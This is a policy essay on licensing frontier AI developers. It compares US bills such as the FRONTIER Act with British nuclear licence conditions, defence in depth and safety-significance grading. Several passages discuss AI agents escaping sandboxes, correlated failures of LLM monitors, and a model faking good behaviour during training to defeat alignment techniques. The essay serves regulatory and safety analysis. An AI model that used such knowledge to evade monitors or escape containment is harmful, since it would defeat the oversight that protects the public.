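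Rules can go out of date quickly, since a threshold or test that makes sense one year may be irrelevant two years later. This is a strong objection to detailed rules in a statute, but a weaker one to licence conditions, because a regulator can change a condition without waiting for the legislature. The regulator has to use that power, though, and give companies enough notice to plan. Conditions that set goals would need changing less often than those that specify thresholds or tests.

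A company could avoid a licence requirement by training its models in a country without one. A threat to do this is credible from a new project but less so from an established one, which has data centres, power contracts and staff that are difficult to move. A government can also attach conditions to selling in its market, as the EU does, but this gives it little control over a model that a company trains and uses internally abroad. An AI agent that escaped there could cross a border in seconds. Strict national licensing could therefore move some of the danger elsewhere without removing it, unless other countries adopted similar conditions.

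**Free speech.** The First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of any system in which people need official permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion and the government changed its rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court held that computer code is speech but that the government may regulate what the code does when somebody runs it. A developer could use *Bernstein* to challenge a licence requirement for publishing model weights, and the government would rely on *Corley* to defend it.

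The risk that a court would strike down a licensing law on free speech grounds depends heavily on which activity the law covers. A ban on publishing weights without consent is more vulnerable than a requirement to keep agents inside a secure network, because securing a network involves little expression. Fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and quick access to a court would also reduce the risk, since the Supreme Court required such protections for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Transparency laws face legal risk too. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that X was likely to win its challenge to part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content.

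### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier regulation should apply to companies based on features such as their spending on AI research and development, rather than to models based on the computing power used to train them. Training compute is an unreliable guide to danger, partly because developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Many of the risks also come from the company as a whole, including how it guards its model weights, what it does with unreleased models, and whether its staff can raise concerns.

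The argument for regulating developers rather than individual models is persuasive for containment. A shutdown system, an incident team and a secure network normally serve many models, and it would be odd to require new ones for each model. Spending is an imperfect trigger, because a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply or obtain a stolen one. A law can reduce that gap by combining a spending test with a test of the model itself.

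Entity-based regulation is compatible with licensing developers, though it is often presented as an alternative to licensing. It conflicts only with licensing each model separately. Nuclear site licences and bank charters are granted to companies. A frontier developer could likewise hold one licence, with conditions on its safety organisation and equipment, and need separate consent only for its most dangerous steps.

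### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill in Congress regulates companies without licensing them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers more duties as they grow:

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
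- A **large frontier developer** has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly compliance audit, and register.
- A **very large frontier developer** has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

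The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a research company that had raised billions but sold almost nothing would owe only the lightest duties. The thresholds may also become outdated, because a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise them by regulation but not lower them, even if more efficient training made smaller models dangerous.

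Developers register much as they do in New York, and no official decides whether they are safe. The bill provides for licensing only the verification organisations, not the developers. Each organisation must submit a plan for assessing developers, and the Under Secretary must find every element of it adequate before granting a licence, which can later be revoked.

The bill is stronger than the state laws in several ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with an empty one. Verification covers internal use, and the verifier must report at least every six months. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have had to be reported within 72 hours.

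The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is less reassuring, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore justify a greater chance of disaster by predicting greater benefits, and such predictions are easy to inflate. The developer must also tell the verifier what it will do about each recommended correction. The bill penalises developers that fail to report this but contains no general duty to make the corrections, although the Under Secretary's regulations could mandate some of them.

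The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal body could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. An order could apply for as long as specified safeguards were missing, which would make it work like a temporary licence condition. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

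The difference from a licence matters most for readiness. Suppose an inspector found that a developer's shutdown system had been broken for a month while its agents behaved normally. A nuclear-style regulator could stop the work until the company repaired the system, because a required safety layer was missing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to show a present or impending catastrophic risk, a term the bill defines much as the state laws do. A broken shutdown system makes a catastrophe harder to stop, but does not by itself show that one is coming. The Secretary therefore probably could not yet halt the work, though verification might lead the company to repair the system sooner.

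The bill is at an early stage. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one.

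The July text would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the target. On 19 November she released an outline that would change this to "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. State laws that protect people more than the federal Act would remain in force, and the Act would override weaker ones. By the end of the month Trahan had not published the full text, and the outline leaves unclear which state laws count as more protective.

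The bill may lose its bipartisan authorship because of the change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted the revisions and that Trahan might proceed without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Three House members from both parties released their own plan the same day, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which one analyst quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* considers weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope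 and timing uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

### Which duties need a licence?

Most of the safety duties in these proposals do not require a licence. A legislature can order every frontier developer to meet them and punish those that refuse, as it does with workplace safety. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

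| Duty | Could an ordinary statute impose it? | What a licence would add |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, report incidents and accept audits | Yes | Little, apart from a stronger penalty |
| Keep shutdown controls, clean backups and trained staff ready | Yes | Conditions that fit one company and change with its systems |
| Prove that safeguards work before starting | Only if the statute makes starting depend on that proof, which is licensing in substance | A regular process for reviewing the proof |
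| Get consent before a dangerous step | Only by creating an approval requirement for that step | Hold points that the regulator can add or move |
| Stop work when a safeguard fails | Yes, through an automatic rule or an official's order | Suspension of the permission, without proof that harm is imminent |

An ordinary statute could achieve much of what the last row describes without requiring developers to hold a licence. It could make it an offence to run a frontier agent without a working shutdown system, and let an inspector halt the work until the developer fixed the problem. The FRONTIER Act does not do this.

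Statutes and licences differ most when nobody yet knows whether a safeguard is good enough. Under an ordinary statute, the developer can usually continue while officials investigate, but under a licence with a hold point, it has to wait for consent. That delay would be hard to justify for most AI work. It is easier to justify for a few steps that a company could not easily reverse, such as giving a much more capable agent access to the systems that control its own shutdown. A legislature could require consent for those steps and impose the readiness duties on every frontier developer by statute, without licensing everything they do.

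## How are layers of protection written into licence conditions?

The 36 standard conditions on a British nuclear site licence require the operator to justify in writing that its plant is safe, to derive limits from that justification, and to stay within them. None of the conditions mentions defence in depth, but inspectors consider layers of protection when they judge whether the justification is adequate. In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of the principles inspectors use, ONR expects several independent barriers between a fault and an accident.

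The company designs the layers of protection itself, but the licence can make them almost as binding as if the regulator had written them. This method could suit frontier AI, where officials don't yet know enough to specify the safeguards.

### The approval formula

ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) contains the full text of the conditions. Twenty-one of the 36 use the same formula, with small variations:

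1. The licensee must "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some purpose, such as training staff or controlling changes to the plant.
2. It must submit for approval whichever parts of those arrangements ONR specifies.
3. Once ONR has approved a part, the licensee may not alter it unless ONR approves the alteration too.

Condition 2, on keeping unauthorised people off the site, is a simple case. Suppose a company's procedure puts two guards on the gate at night and gives staff blue passes. ONR asks for the part on night staffing and approves it. The company may still change the colour of the passes freely, but if it cuts the night shift to one guard without asking ONR, it breaches its licence, even if it could show that one guard is enough.

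The procedure binds the company even before ONR approves any of it, though less tightly. The company must "implement" the procedure, which means doing what it has written, and the procedure must be "adequate", so following a poor one is not compliance. Until ONR approves a part, the company may rewrite that part as long as the new version is also adequate. The company loses that freedom on approval, and ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* for Condition 23 describes approved rules as "frozen".

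The American state laws on frontier AI include an equivalent of only the first step, and they omit the word "adequate". Adding that word would let a regulator challenge an empty framework. A power of approval would stop a company from dropping an inconvenient promise when competition increased.

ONR freezes only the parts it thinks it needs to control closely, which saves officials' time and lets the company improve the rest. But a company may keep using an outdated method because changing it means another application. ONR can get round this by revising or withdrawing an approval under Condition 1, or by agreeing to suspend an approved operating rule temporarily under Condition 23. The licensee remains responsible for safety even when ONR has approved a procedure, and cannot delegate that responsibility, so it could not use the approval to excuse an accident.

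A few conditions directly require a particular result. Condition 27 forbids the licensee to operate a plant unless "suitable and sufficient safety mechanisms, devices and circuits" are connected and in good working order. Condition 34 requires the licensee to contain radioactive material, so far as is reasonably practicable, and to make sure none escapes undetected. These duties apply whatever the licensee has written in its own procedures.

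### From safety case to operating rule to instruction

Conditions 14, 23 and 24 turn the safety case into rules and instructions for the people who run the plant. Condition 14 requires arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every stage from design to decommissioning. Under Condition 23, the licensee must have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the case must identify the limits and conditions that keep the operation safe. These are known as operating rules, and the licensee must comply with them at all times. Condition 24 requires written instructions for such operations, including what staff must do to comply with the operating rules.

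ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* gives the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling dangerous material. Suppose analysis shows that the glovebox can safely hold four canisters of plutonium, but cannot show that a fifth would be safe. Too much plutonium in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction. The licensee would then set three limits:

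- **Normal operation:** no more than one canister at a time, if the work needs only one.
- **Protection against faults:** safety measures that prevent more than two canisters from being present.
- **Safety limit:** four canisters, the most that the analysis supports.

A worker who brings in a second canister by mistake has broken a rule but is still well short of danger. The instruction under Condition 24 would tell workers how to move canisters in and out. ONR wants licensees to keep rules and instructions separate, because a rule defines a state that somebody can check, while an instruction tells people what to do.

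*Control of Operations in the Nuclear Industry* (Trimble, 2004) compares the limit of safe operation to a fence set back from a slope. The ground just beyond the fence may be safe, but nobody has shown that it is. A company that wants to move the fence must do more analysis to find out whether it is approaching a gentle slope or a cliff. Trimble, who was a nuclear inspector, notes that power reactors run close to their limits because hotter coolant is more profitable. Operators have no such incentive to keep a tank of radioactive waste near boiling point. Frontier AI is more like the reactor, since an agent with wider access and less supervision can often do more work, so developers will have a commercial reason to ask for looser limits.

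ONR calls the link between the safety case, the rules and the instructions a "golden thread". An engineer who finds a daily check tedious can trace the instruction to the rule behind it, and the rule to the accident it guards against, before proposing to drop the check. Inspectors use the same link to find rules that have no basis in the safety case, such as those that serve a commercial target. ONR can also require the licensee to submit its operating rules to a nuclear safety committee. The committee has at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation, and the licensee must tell ONR if it rejects the committee's advice.

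Staff should be able to understand an operating rule and measure whether they are complying with it. ONR discourages words such as "approximately", and Trimble sees no point in a rule if compliance can be shown only by a calculation after the event. How often compliance must be checked depends on the hazard. ONR accepts that complying "at all times" may sometimes mean checking once per shift. An AI agent could do a lot of damage in one shift, so its limits would need continuous automatic checks.

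Condition 23 also covers every limit the safety case relies on, "explicit or implicit", whether or not the company has labelled it an operating rule. If an AI developer's safety case assumed that staff would review every alert within ten minutes, a similar condition would require the developer to meet that limit even if it appeared in no list of rules.

Operating rules can allow for equipment that is temporarily out of service. British nuclear power stations generally use "technical specifications", which set out how long a reactor may run with reduced protection. In ONR's example, a reactor normally needs four emergency feed pumps. The rules might allow it to run with three for 24 hours during maintenance, perhaps at lower power, and with two for a shorter period before staff must begin a controlled shutdown. The company sets these limits in advance, so staff don't have to decide what is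 safe while under pressure to meet a production target. A comparable AI rule might let agents work for two hours after one of their monitors failed, but only without internet access.

### Hold points

Conditions 19 and 21 control how a new plant comes into use. Condition 19 applies to construction and installation. The licensee must divide the work into stages where appropriate and prepare documents to justify its safety. ONR can specify that the licensee may not start, or move from one stage to the next, without its consent. It can also halt the work.

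Condition 21 does the same for commissioning, when the licensee makes the plant operational and checks that it behaves as the designers assumed. Qualified people must control and witness the tests, and the licensee must keep full records of them. Normal operation cannot begin until the licensee has considered the test report and a safety case that takes account of every change since construction started. ONR can ask for this safety case and require the licensee to get ONR's consent before operation begins. Conditions 20, 22 and 35 allow similar staged consents when the licensee changes a design during construction, modifies an existing plant or decommissions one.

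Approval fixes the method that a company will use, while consent permits a particular step. The hold points apply only where ONR specifies them, so ONR can require consent before a dangerous step without delaying routine ones.

Evaluating a new AI model is similar to commissioning a reactor, since people run the system before they have confirmed how it behaves. Nuclear licence conditions also apply during tests, and for a new installation ONR can require consent before the first nuclear material arrives on site. Several of the AI breaches of 2026 happened during evaluations, so an AI regulator might likewise require consent before a model's first test with network access.

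AI development often lacks the fairly obvious stages of reactor construction. A developer can start using a saved version of a model internally while still training the next one, so a condition that applied when training was "complete" would be easy to avoid. Defining the stages by what the model is allowed to access would be safer.

### Which conditions serve which level?

The table below sorts only the main licence conditions by level of defence, and some of them serve more than one level. The sorting is an interpretation based on ONR's guidance, because the licence does not group its conditions this way.

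| Level of defence | Main conditions | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent deviations | 14, 17, 19, 20, 21, 22 | Safety cases for the design, quality management, and control of construction, testing and modifications |
| 2. Detect and correct them | 23, 24, 26, 28 | Limits on normal operation, written instructions, qualified supervision and maintenance |
| 3. Control accidents | 23, 27 | Limits and automatic settings for foreseen faults, and working safety mechanisms |
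| 4. Limit severe accidents | 11, 23 | Emergency arrangements, and limits that guide staff during a slow accident |
| 5. Respond off site | 11 | Emergency arrangements that the licensee makes in consultation with outside bodies |

Condition 23, on operating rules, provides much of the protection from level 2 onwards. ONR suggests arranging the rules so that a fault cannot pass from one level to the next without breaking at least one of them. Staff can then tell from a breach how far the fault has gone. Level 1 needs fewer operating rules, because careful design and construction should have met most of its requirements before operators take over.

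At level 4, operating rules are useful only if staff have time to act. ONR tells inspectors not to expect level 4 rules at every type of facility, because some accidents move from level 3 to level 5 too quickly for anyone to intervene. If an AI agent that breaks out of its sandbox also moves too quickly for staff to intervene, the developer would need an automatic shutdown or stronger protection at level 3.

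ONR's draft principles also rank safeguards by how much has to go right for them to work. Passive safeguards such as radiation shielding come first, followed by automatic systems, systems that staff must switch on, and procedures. For AI, a computer with no network connection is close to a passive safeguard. Software that automatically blocks suspicious traffic would rank below it, and a policy of asking staff to read the logs would rank last. ONR adds that a company with a good passive safeguard may still need the others.

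### Why the layers must be independent

Each added layer should reduce the risk further, but common-cause failure limits the reduction.

Suppose three safeguards protect against the same accident, and each fails in 10 of every 100 demands (occasions when it is needed). If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 in 100 demands. Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all three in 2 of every 100 demands. Each safeguard still fails 10 times in 100 overall, so it fails for its own reasons in 8 of the other 98. The chance of a joint failure is then:

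0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08 ÷ 0.98)³ ≈ 0.0205

This is about 2.05 in 100 demands, roughly twenty times the figure for safeguards that fail independently. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each has the same failure rate in both cases.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the chance that all the safeguards fail together only to about 2.00 in 100. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would reduce it to about 1.07 in 100, even if each of the original three safeguards still failed 10 times in 100. A regulator that can require only one improvement should usually require the company to address the shared cause.

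ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) describes four main ways safeguards can depend on each other. The AI examples below are analogies.

| What the safeguards share | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A service | One electricity supply | One administrator account that controls the sandbox and the monitor |
| A location | Equipment exposed to the same leak | An agent and its monitor running on the same server |
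| A way of working | Devices that all fail under excess pressure | An agent and its monitor built from the same model |
| Human error | The same maintenance mistake on several pumps | One wrong setting copied to every sandbox |

ONR cites the Fukushima accident of 2011, in which a single event disrupted all the safety systems, however diverse or widely separated they were. It also cites a generating site where inadequate maintenance left many safety systems corroded, some so badly that people debated whether they would still work. Operators can reduce such risks by using different kinds of equipment, keeping them physically apart and having different teams maintain them.

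ONR also limits the reliability a company can claim for a single system, however many duplicate parts it contains. The lowest failure rate a company can claim is typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 times the system is needed. A company that needs greater reliability must add a different kind of system. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from multiplying its safeguards' failure rates to calculate a combined rate unless it had tested the safeguards together.

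Recent research suggests that such a rule would make a difference. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text for dangerous patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked, and 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Only 1.3% got past both the fixed rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected for independent errors.

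Yang also found that improving one safeguard did not necessarily improve the safeguards' combined performance. With extra rules for cloud services, the rule set missed a fifth fewer actions, but it stopped no more of the actions that a panel of three judges had missed. A regulator that scored each layer separately would have credited an improvement that had no effect on the combined result.

These results may overstate how well the safeguards would work against a hostile agent. An agent trying to escape might adapt its actions to get past them, which nobody in the study did. The rules missed more than half of one set of actions outside their intended area, and pairing them with a judge gave only about half the benefit the two would give if they were fully independent.

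Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when the models were more accurate. If this holds for safety monitors, a second monitor may add less protection as monitors improve. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and concludes that counting providers can overstate how diverse a system is.

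The methods developers use to train models to be safe may have the same problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven techniques against seven ways they could fail. The techniques that are cheap and fit easily into current training share almost all of their failure modes. For example, a model that only pretended to be well behaved during training could defeat several of them at once. The analysis is exploratory and based on reasoning, so it does not show how often such failures would happen.

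The research is at an early stage, and much of it measures mistakes on tests rather than failures in real incidents. But it gives a regulator good reason to ask for different kinds of safeguards, such as fixed rules, model-based monitors and hard limits on access.

### An illustrative AI condition

The draft below applies the British formula to containment. It is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill.

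> *Illustrative condition on containing AI agents*
>
> 1. The licensee shall make and implement adequate arrangements to keep every AI agent it runs, including those in training, testing and internal use, within the agent's authorised access.
> 2. The arrangements shall include successive safeguards. The licensee shall test them together and show that no single fault, password or model weakness is likely to defeat them all.
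> 3. The licensee shall produce an adequate safety case for each class of agent and derive from it measurable limits on the agents' access and numbers. It shall keep the agents within those limits at all times.
> 4. The licensee shall submit for approval whichever arrangements and limits the regulator specifies, and shall not change an approved arrangement or limit without fresh approval.
> 5. Where the regulator so specifies, the licensee shall not give a class of agent a new kind of access without the regulator's consent.

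Suppose a developer has shown that its shutdown system can stop 4,000 copies of an agent within a minute, but has not tested it with more. Following the glovebox example, it might limit normal work to 1,000 copies, set its software to refuse to run more than 2,000, and treat 4,000 as the safety limit. It would also write instructions for engineers on how to request new copies and shut down old ones. If the regulator approved the limit of 1,000, the developer would need permission to raise it to 1,500, even to meet a deadline, but could redesign the request form without asking.

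### Where the analogy fails

AI models change much more often than reactors. Under ONR policy, licensees should review every safety case at least every ten years, whereas a developer may change a model, its instructions or its tools every week. If every change needed approval, either the work would stop or officials would approve changes without reading them. It would be more practical for officials to approve limits on what an agent can reach, and let the developer change the model within those limits. However, a more capable model may defeat an unchanged safeguard, so the safety case would have to specify how large an increase in capability requires a new review.

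A developer may not know that one of its safeguards has changed. In 50 of the 112 batches in Yang's study, the provider of one judge supplied a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the model name recorded with each call. A developer that used another company's model as a monitor could therefore breach paragraph 4 of the illustrative condition without realising it, unless it kept and checked such records.

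AI models are also easier to move than nuclear material. A nuclear licence covers one site, and Condition 5 requires consent before the licensee sends nuclear material to most other places in the United Kingdom. The licensee must normally keep records of each shipment for 30 years, or for 50 years after a theft or loss. A stocktake can reveal missing plutonium but not a stolen copy of a model, because the original is still there. Developers also run models in other companies' data centres, so an AI licence would have to cover every copy the developer runs, wherever it is. Withdrawing the licence would not disable a copy that somebody else holds.

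The most serious difference is that AI has no agreed safe operating limits. Engineers can calculate the glovebox's limit of four canisters from the physics of chain reactions, but there is no equivalent calculation for how capable an AI agent can become, or how much access it can have, before it is dangerous.

ONR allows operators to measure a substitute when they cannot measure the dangerous quantity directly, but the safety case must define an unambiguous relationship between the two. Training compute does not meet this standard because it does not predict danger reliably enough. The number of copies is easy to measure, but the limit of 4,000 is based on the capacity of the shutdown system. A single agent might still cause serious harm before anyone used that system.

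The first operating rules for AI would therefore mostly limit what agents can reach and how long the developer may take to stop them, because an inspector can check both. Compliance would not prove the agents were safe. Even in the nuclear industry, where the limits are much better understood, ONR does not accept compliance with the operating rules as proof that a licensee has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

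## How are requirements graded by safety significance?

Officials cannot approve every change that a frontier developer makes, and strict safeguards are expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A licence therefore needs a way to identify the safeguards and changes that deserve the closest control. Nuclear regulators grade items by safety significance, the extra risk if an item fails. AI rules mostly grade the model or the company instead.

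### Three questions about each safeguard

A company grades a safeguard by asking how much harm would follow if it failed, how often it has to work, and whether another layer would catch the failure. The grade determines who must approve the safeguard, how often it is tested, and how freely the company may change it.

A safeguard's significance depends on how much expected damage its loss would add, so a rarely used safeguard can matter more than one in constant use. Suppose a filter stops 1,000 small incidents a year, each of which would cost $100,000. If the filter broke, another layer would still catch 99 in every 100, so the extra damage would be 10 × $100,000, or $1 million a year. Now suppose an emergency switch is needed only once in ten years, but nothing else would stop the accident, which would cost $1 billion. Losing the switch would add 0.1 × $1 billion, or $100 million a year,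 in expected damage. On these invented numbers, the switch is a hundred times as significant as the filter.

The safety significance calculation doesn't include the failure rate of the filter or the switch, because it starts from the assumption that the item has failed. The failure rate matters afterwards, when the company has to show that the item is reliable enough for its class. Classifying items without failure rates is helpful for AI, where those rates are hard to measure.

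### Classifying changes in Britain

Three of ONR's standard conditions require the licensee to classify changes "according to their safety significance". Condition 20 applies to design changes during construction, Condition 22 to modifications and experiments on an existing plant, and Condition 36 to changes in the licensee's organisation or resources.

The conditions define these terms broadly. A modification is any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, including repairs. An experiment is any test or non-routine activity apart from commissioning and scheduled maintenance. The company therefore has to examine nearly every change that may affect safety before treating it as minor. If an AI licence used these definitions, a developer would have to classify a new evaluation of an agent's hacking skills before running it.

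All three conditions also require documents that justify the safety of the change. Unlike the other two, Condition 36 has no staged consents, but ONR can order the company to halt the change. A similar condition would be useful for AI, because disbanding the incident team or reassigning the engineers who maintain the shutdown system could weaken containment without altering a model, so no test of the model would reveal it.

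The licensee classifies its own changes, which gives it a reason to call an inconvenient change minor. To counter this, Condition 3, on property transactions, requires the company to document why it chose the classification. Under the other three conditions, ONR can freeze the classification scheme by approving it. A company could still divide one large change into several small ones. An AI developer might do this unintentionally, because a year of minor updates can produce a much more capable agent. A classification clause for AI should therefore require the developer to assess the combined effect of all changes since the last full review.

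ONR also expects companies to grade their operating rules, the limits that they derive from the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide* for Condition 23 suggests four factors:

- the risk of harm, which combines the likelihood of the accident with its consequences if nothing mitigated them;
- how directly a breach of the rule leads to harm, or whether other things would have to fail as well;
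- which levels of defence in depth the rule supports, with particular weight on rules that span several levels;
- how much control operators have over the quantity that the rule limits.

The guide does not prescribe the categories, and many companies devise their own. For the most important category of rules, ONR expects the company to make someone it has formally authorised responsible for compliance, and to collect the rules in as few documents as it reasonably can. Less important rules can go into the operating instructions.

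These factors can conflict, so it would be a mistake to grade an emergency shutdown control by its level alone. ONR prefers to keep a fault within normal operation rather than deal with its consequences later, which might suggest a low grade for this control. But if an agent has already escaped and nothing else can stop it, a fault in the control leads directly to harm.

### Sorting equipment in the United States

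American nuclear plants can sort their equipment as well as their changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) created the scheme for equipment, under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.69. It also sorts items "according to their safety significance". The scheme is voluntary, and a plant that does not adopt it continues to follow the ordinary requirements.

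Under the current text in eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, each item falls into one of four risk-informed safety classes (RISCs) based on two criteria. The first is whether the item is "safety-related", an older label for equipment that must work in the standard accidents that designers plan for. The second is whether it performs a safety-significant function, meaning one whose loss could seriously affect defence in depth, safety margins or risk.

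| | Performs a safety-significant function | Performs only functions of low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

For RISC-1 and RISC-2 equipment, the plant operator must check that maintenance and other treatment support the performance it assumed when it sorted the items. It must also monitor their performance and report any event that prevented, or would have prevented, an item from performing a safety-significant function. RISC-3 equipment is exempt from many of the special requirements, including the standard quality assurance programme, but the operator must still inspect and test it, correct faults promptly, and have reasonable confidence that it would work in an accident. RISC-4 equipment is exempt from the same requirements, and the rule sets no equivalent duties for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission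 stresses that the operator may not relax the requirements for an item of high safety significance.

RISC-2 is the most instructive class for AI because it contains equipment that nobody had labelled as safety equipment but turns out to matter for safety. A developer's login server might be an example. The company regards it as ordinary office software, but if engineers need to log in to shut down an agent, a fault in the server could disable the shutdown control.

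The rule also restricts how a plant may assign the classes. The plant must use a peer-reviewed probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how combinations of failures could cause an accident, and separately consider events and operating conditions that the model omits. A panel with expertise in five fields, including plant operation and safety analysis, assigns the classes, and it must classify whole systems rather than pick out convenient components. The evaluations must cover common-cause failure and show that any increase in the risk of severe accidents would be small. The commission must approve the classification process before the plant uses it, and the plant must record its reasons before it removes any requirement from an item. The plant must then review the classes at least once every two refuelling outages.

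### AI rules grade the model or the company

Most AI laws use training compute or revenue to decide who has extra duties. The EU's threshold is based on compute, New York and Illinois combine compute with revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would add a spending test. Officials can use these thresholds to decide which developers to supervise, but not which of a developer's safeguards to test first.

Company frameworks grade requirements by a model's dangerous capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels in each. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. According to a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology triggers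 security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse. A High rating for self-improvement triggers security controls. The framework did not yet specify the response to a Critical rating.

OpenAI had to use the Critical level in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model Astra. By 1 September it had enough evidence to assign one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin reports that OpenAI had meanwhile begun to rewrite the framework.

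Anthropic's threshold for AI research works differently. The company crosses it when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share prospectus amendment of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier judgment concerns a single model.

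OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide capability limits, under which each developer would prove that its safeguards are adequate before passing a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

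All of these schemes grade the model, the company or its progress, whereas safety significance grades an individual safeguard or a change to it. A regulator needs both kinds of grading. A capability level can show that a model needs strong containment, and safety significance can then show which parts of that containment need the strictest testing.

OpenAI comes close to grading safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. As the model gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls become more important. The model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. This account of how a safeguard's importance varies with its setting is sensible, but it does not assign each safeguard a class with fixed duties.

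### What the company frameworks contain

The most detailed comparison of company frameworks suggests that few of them set a clear standard for containment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A statement that a company "may consider" a measure earned less than a firm commitment. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

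Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall by copying one another's better provisions.

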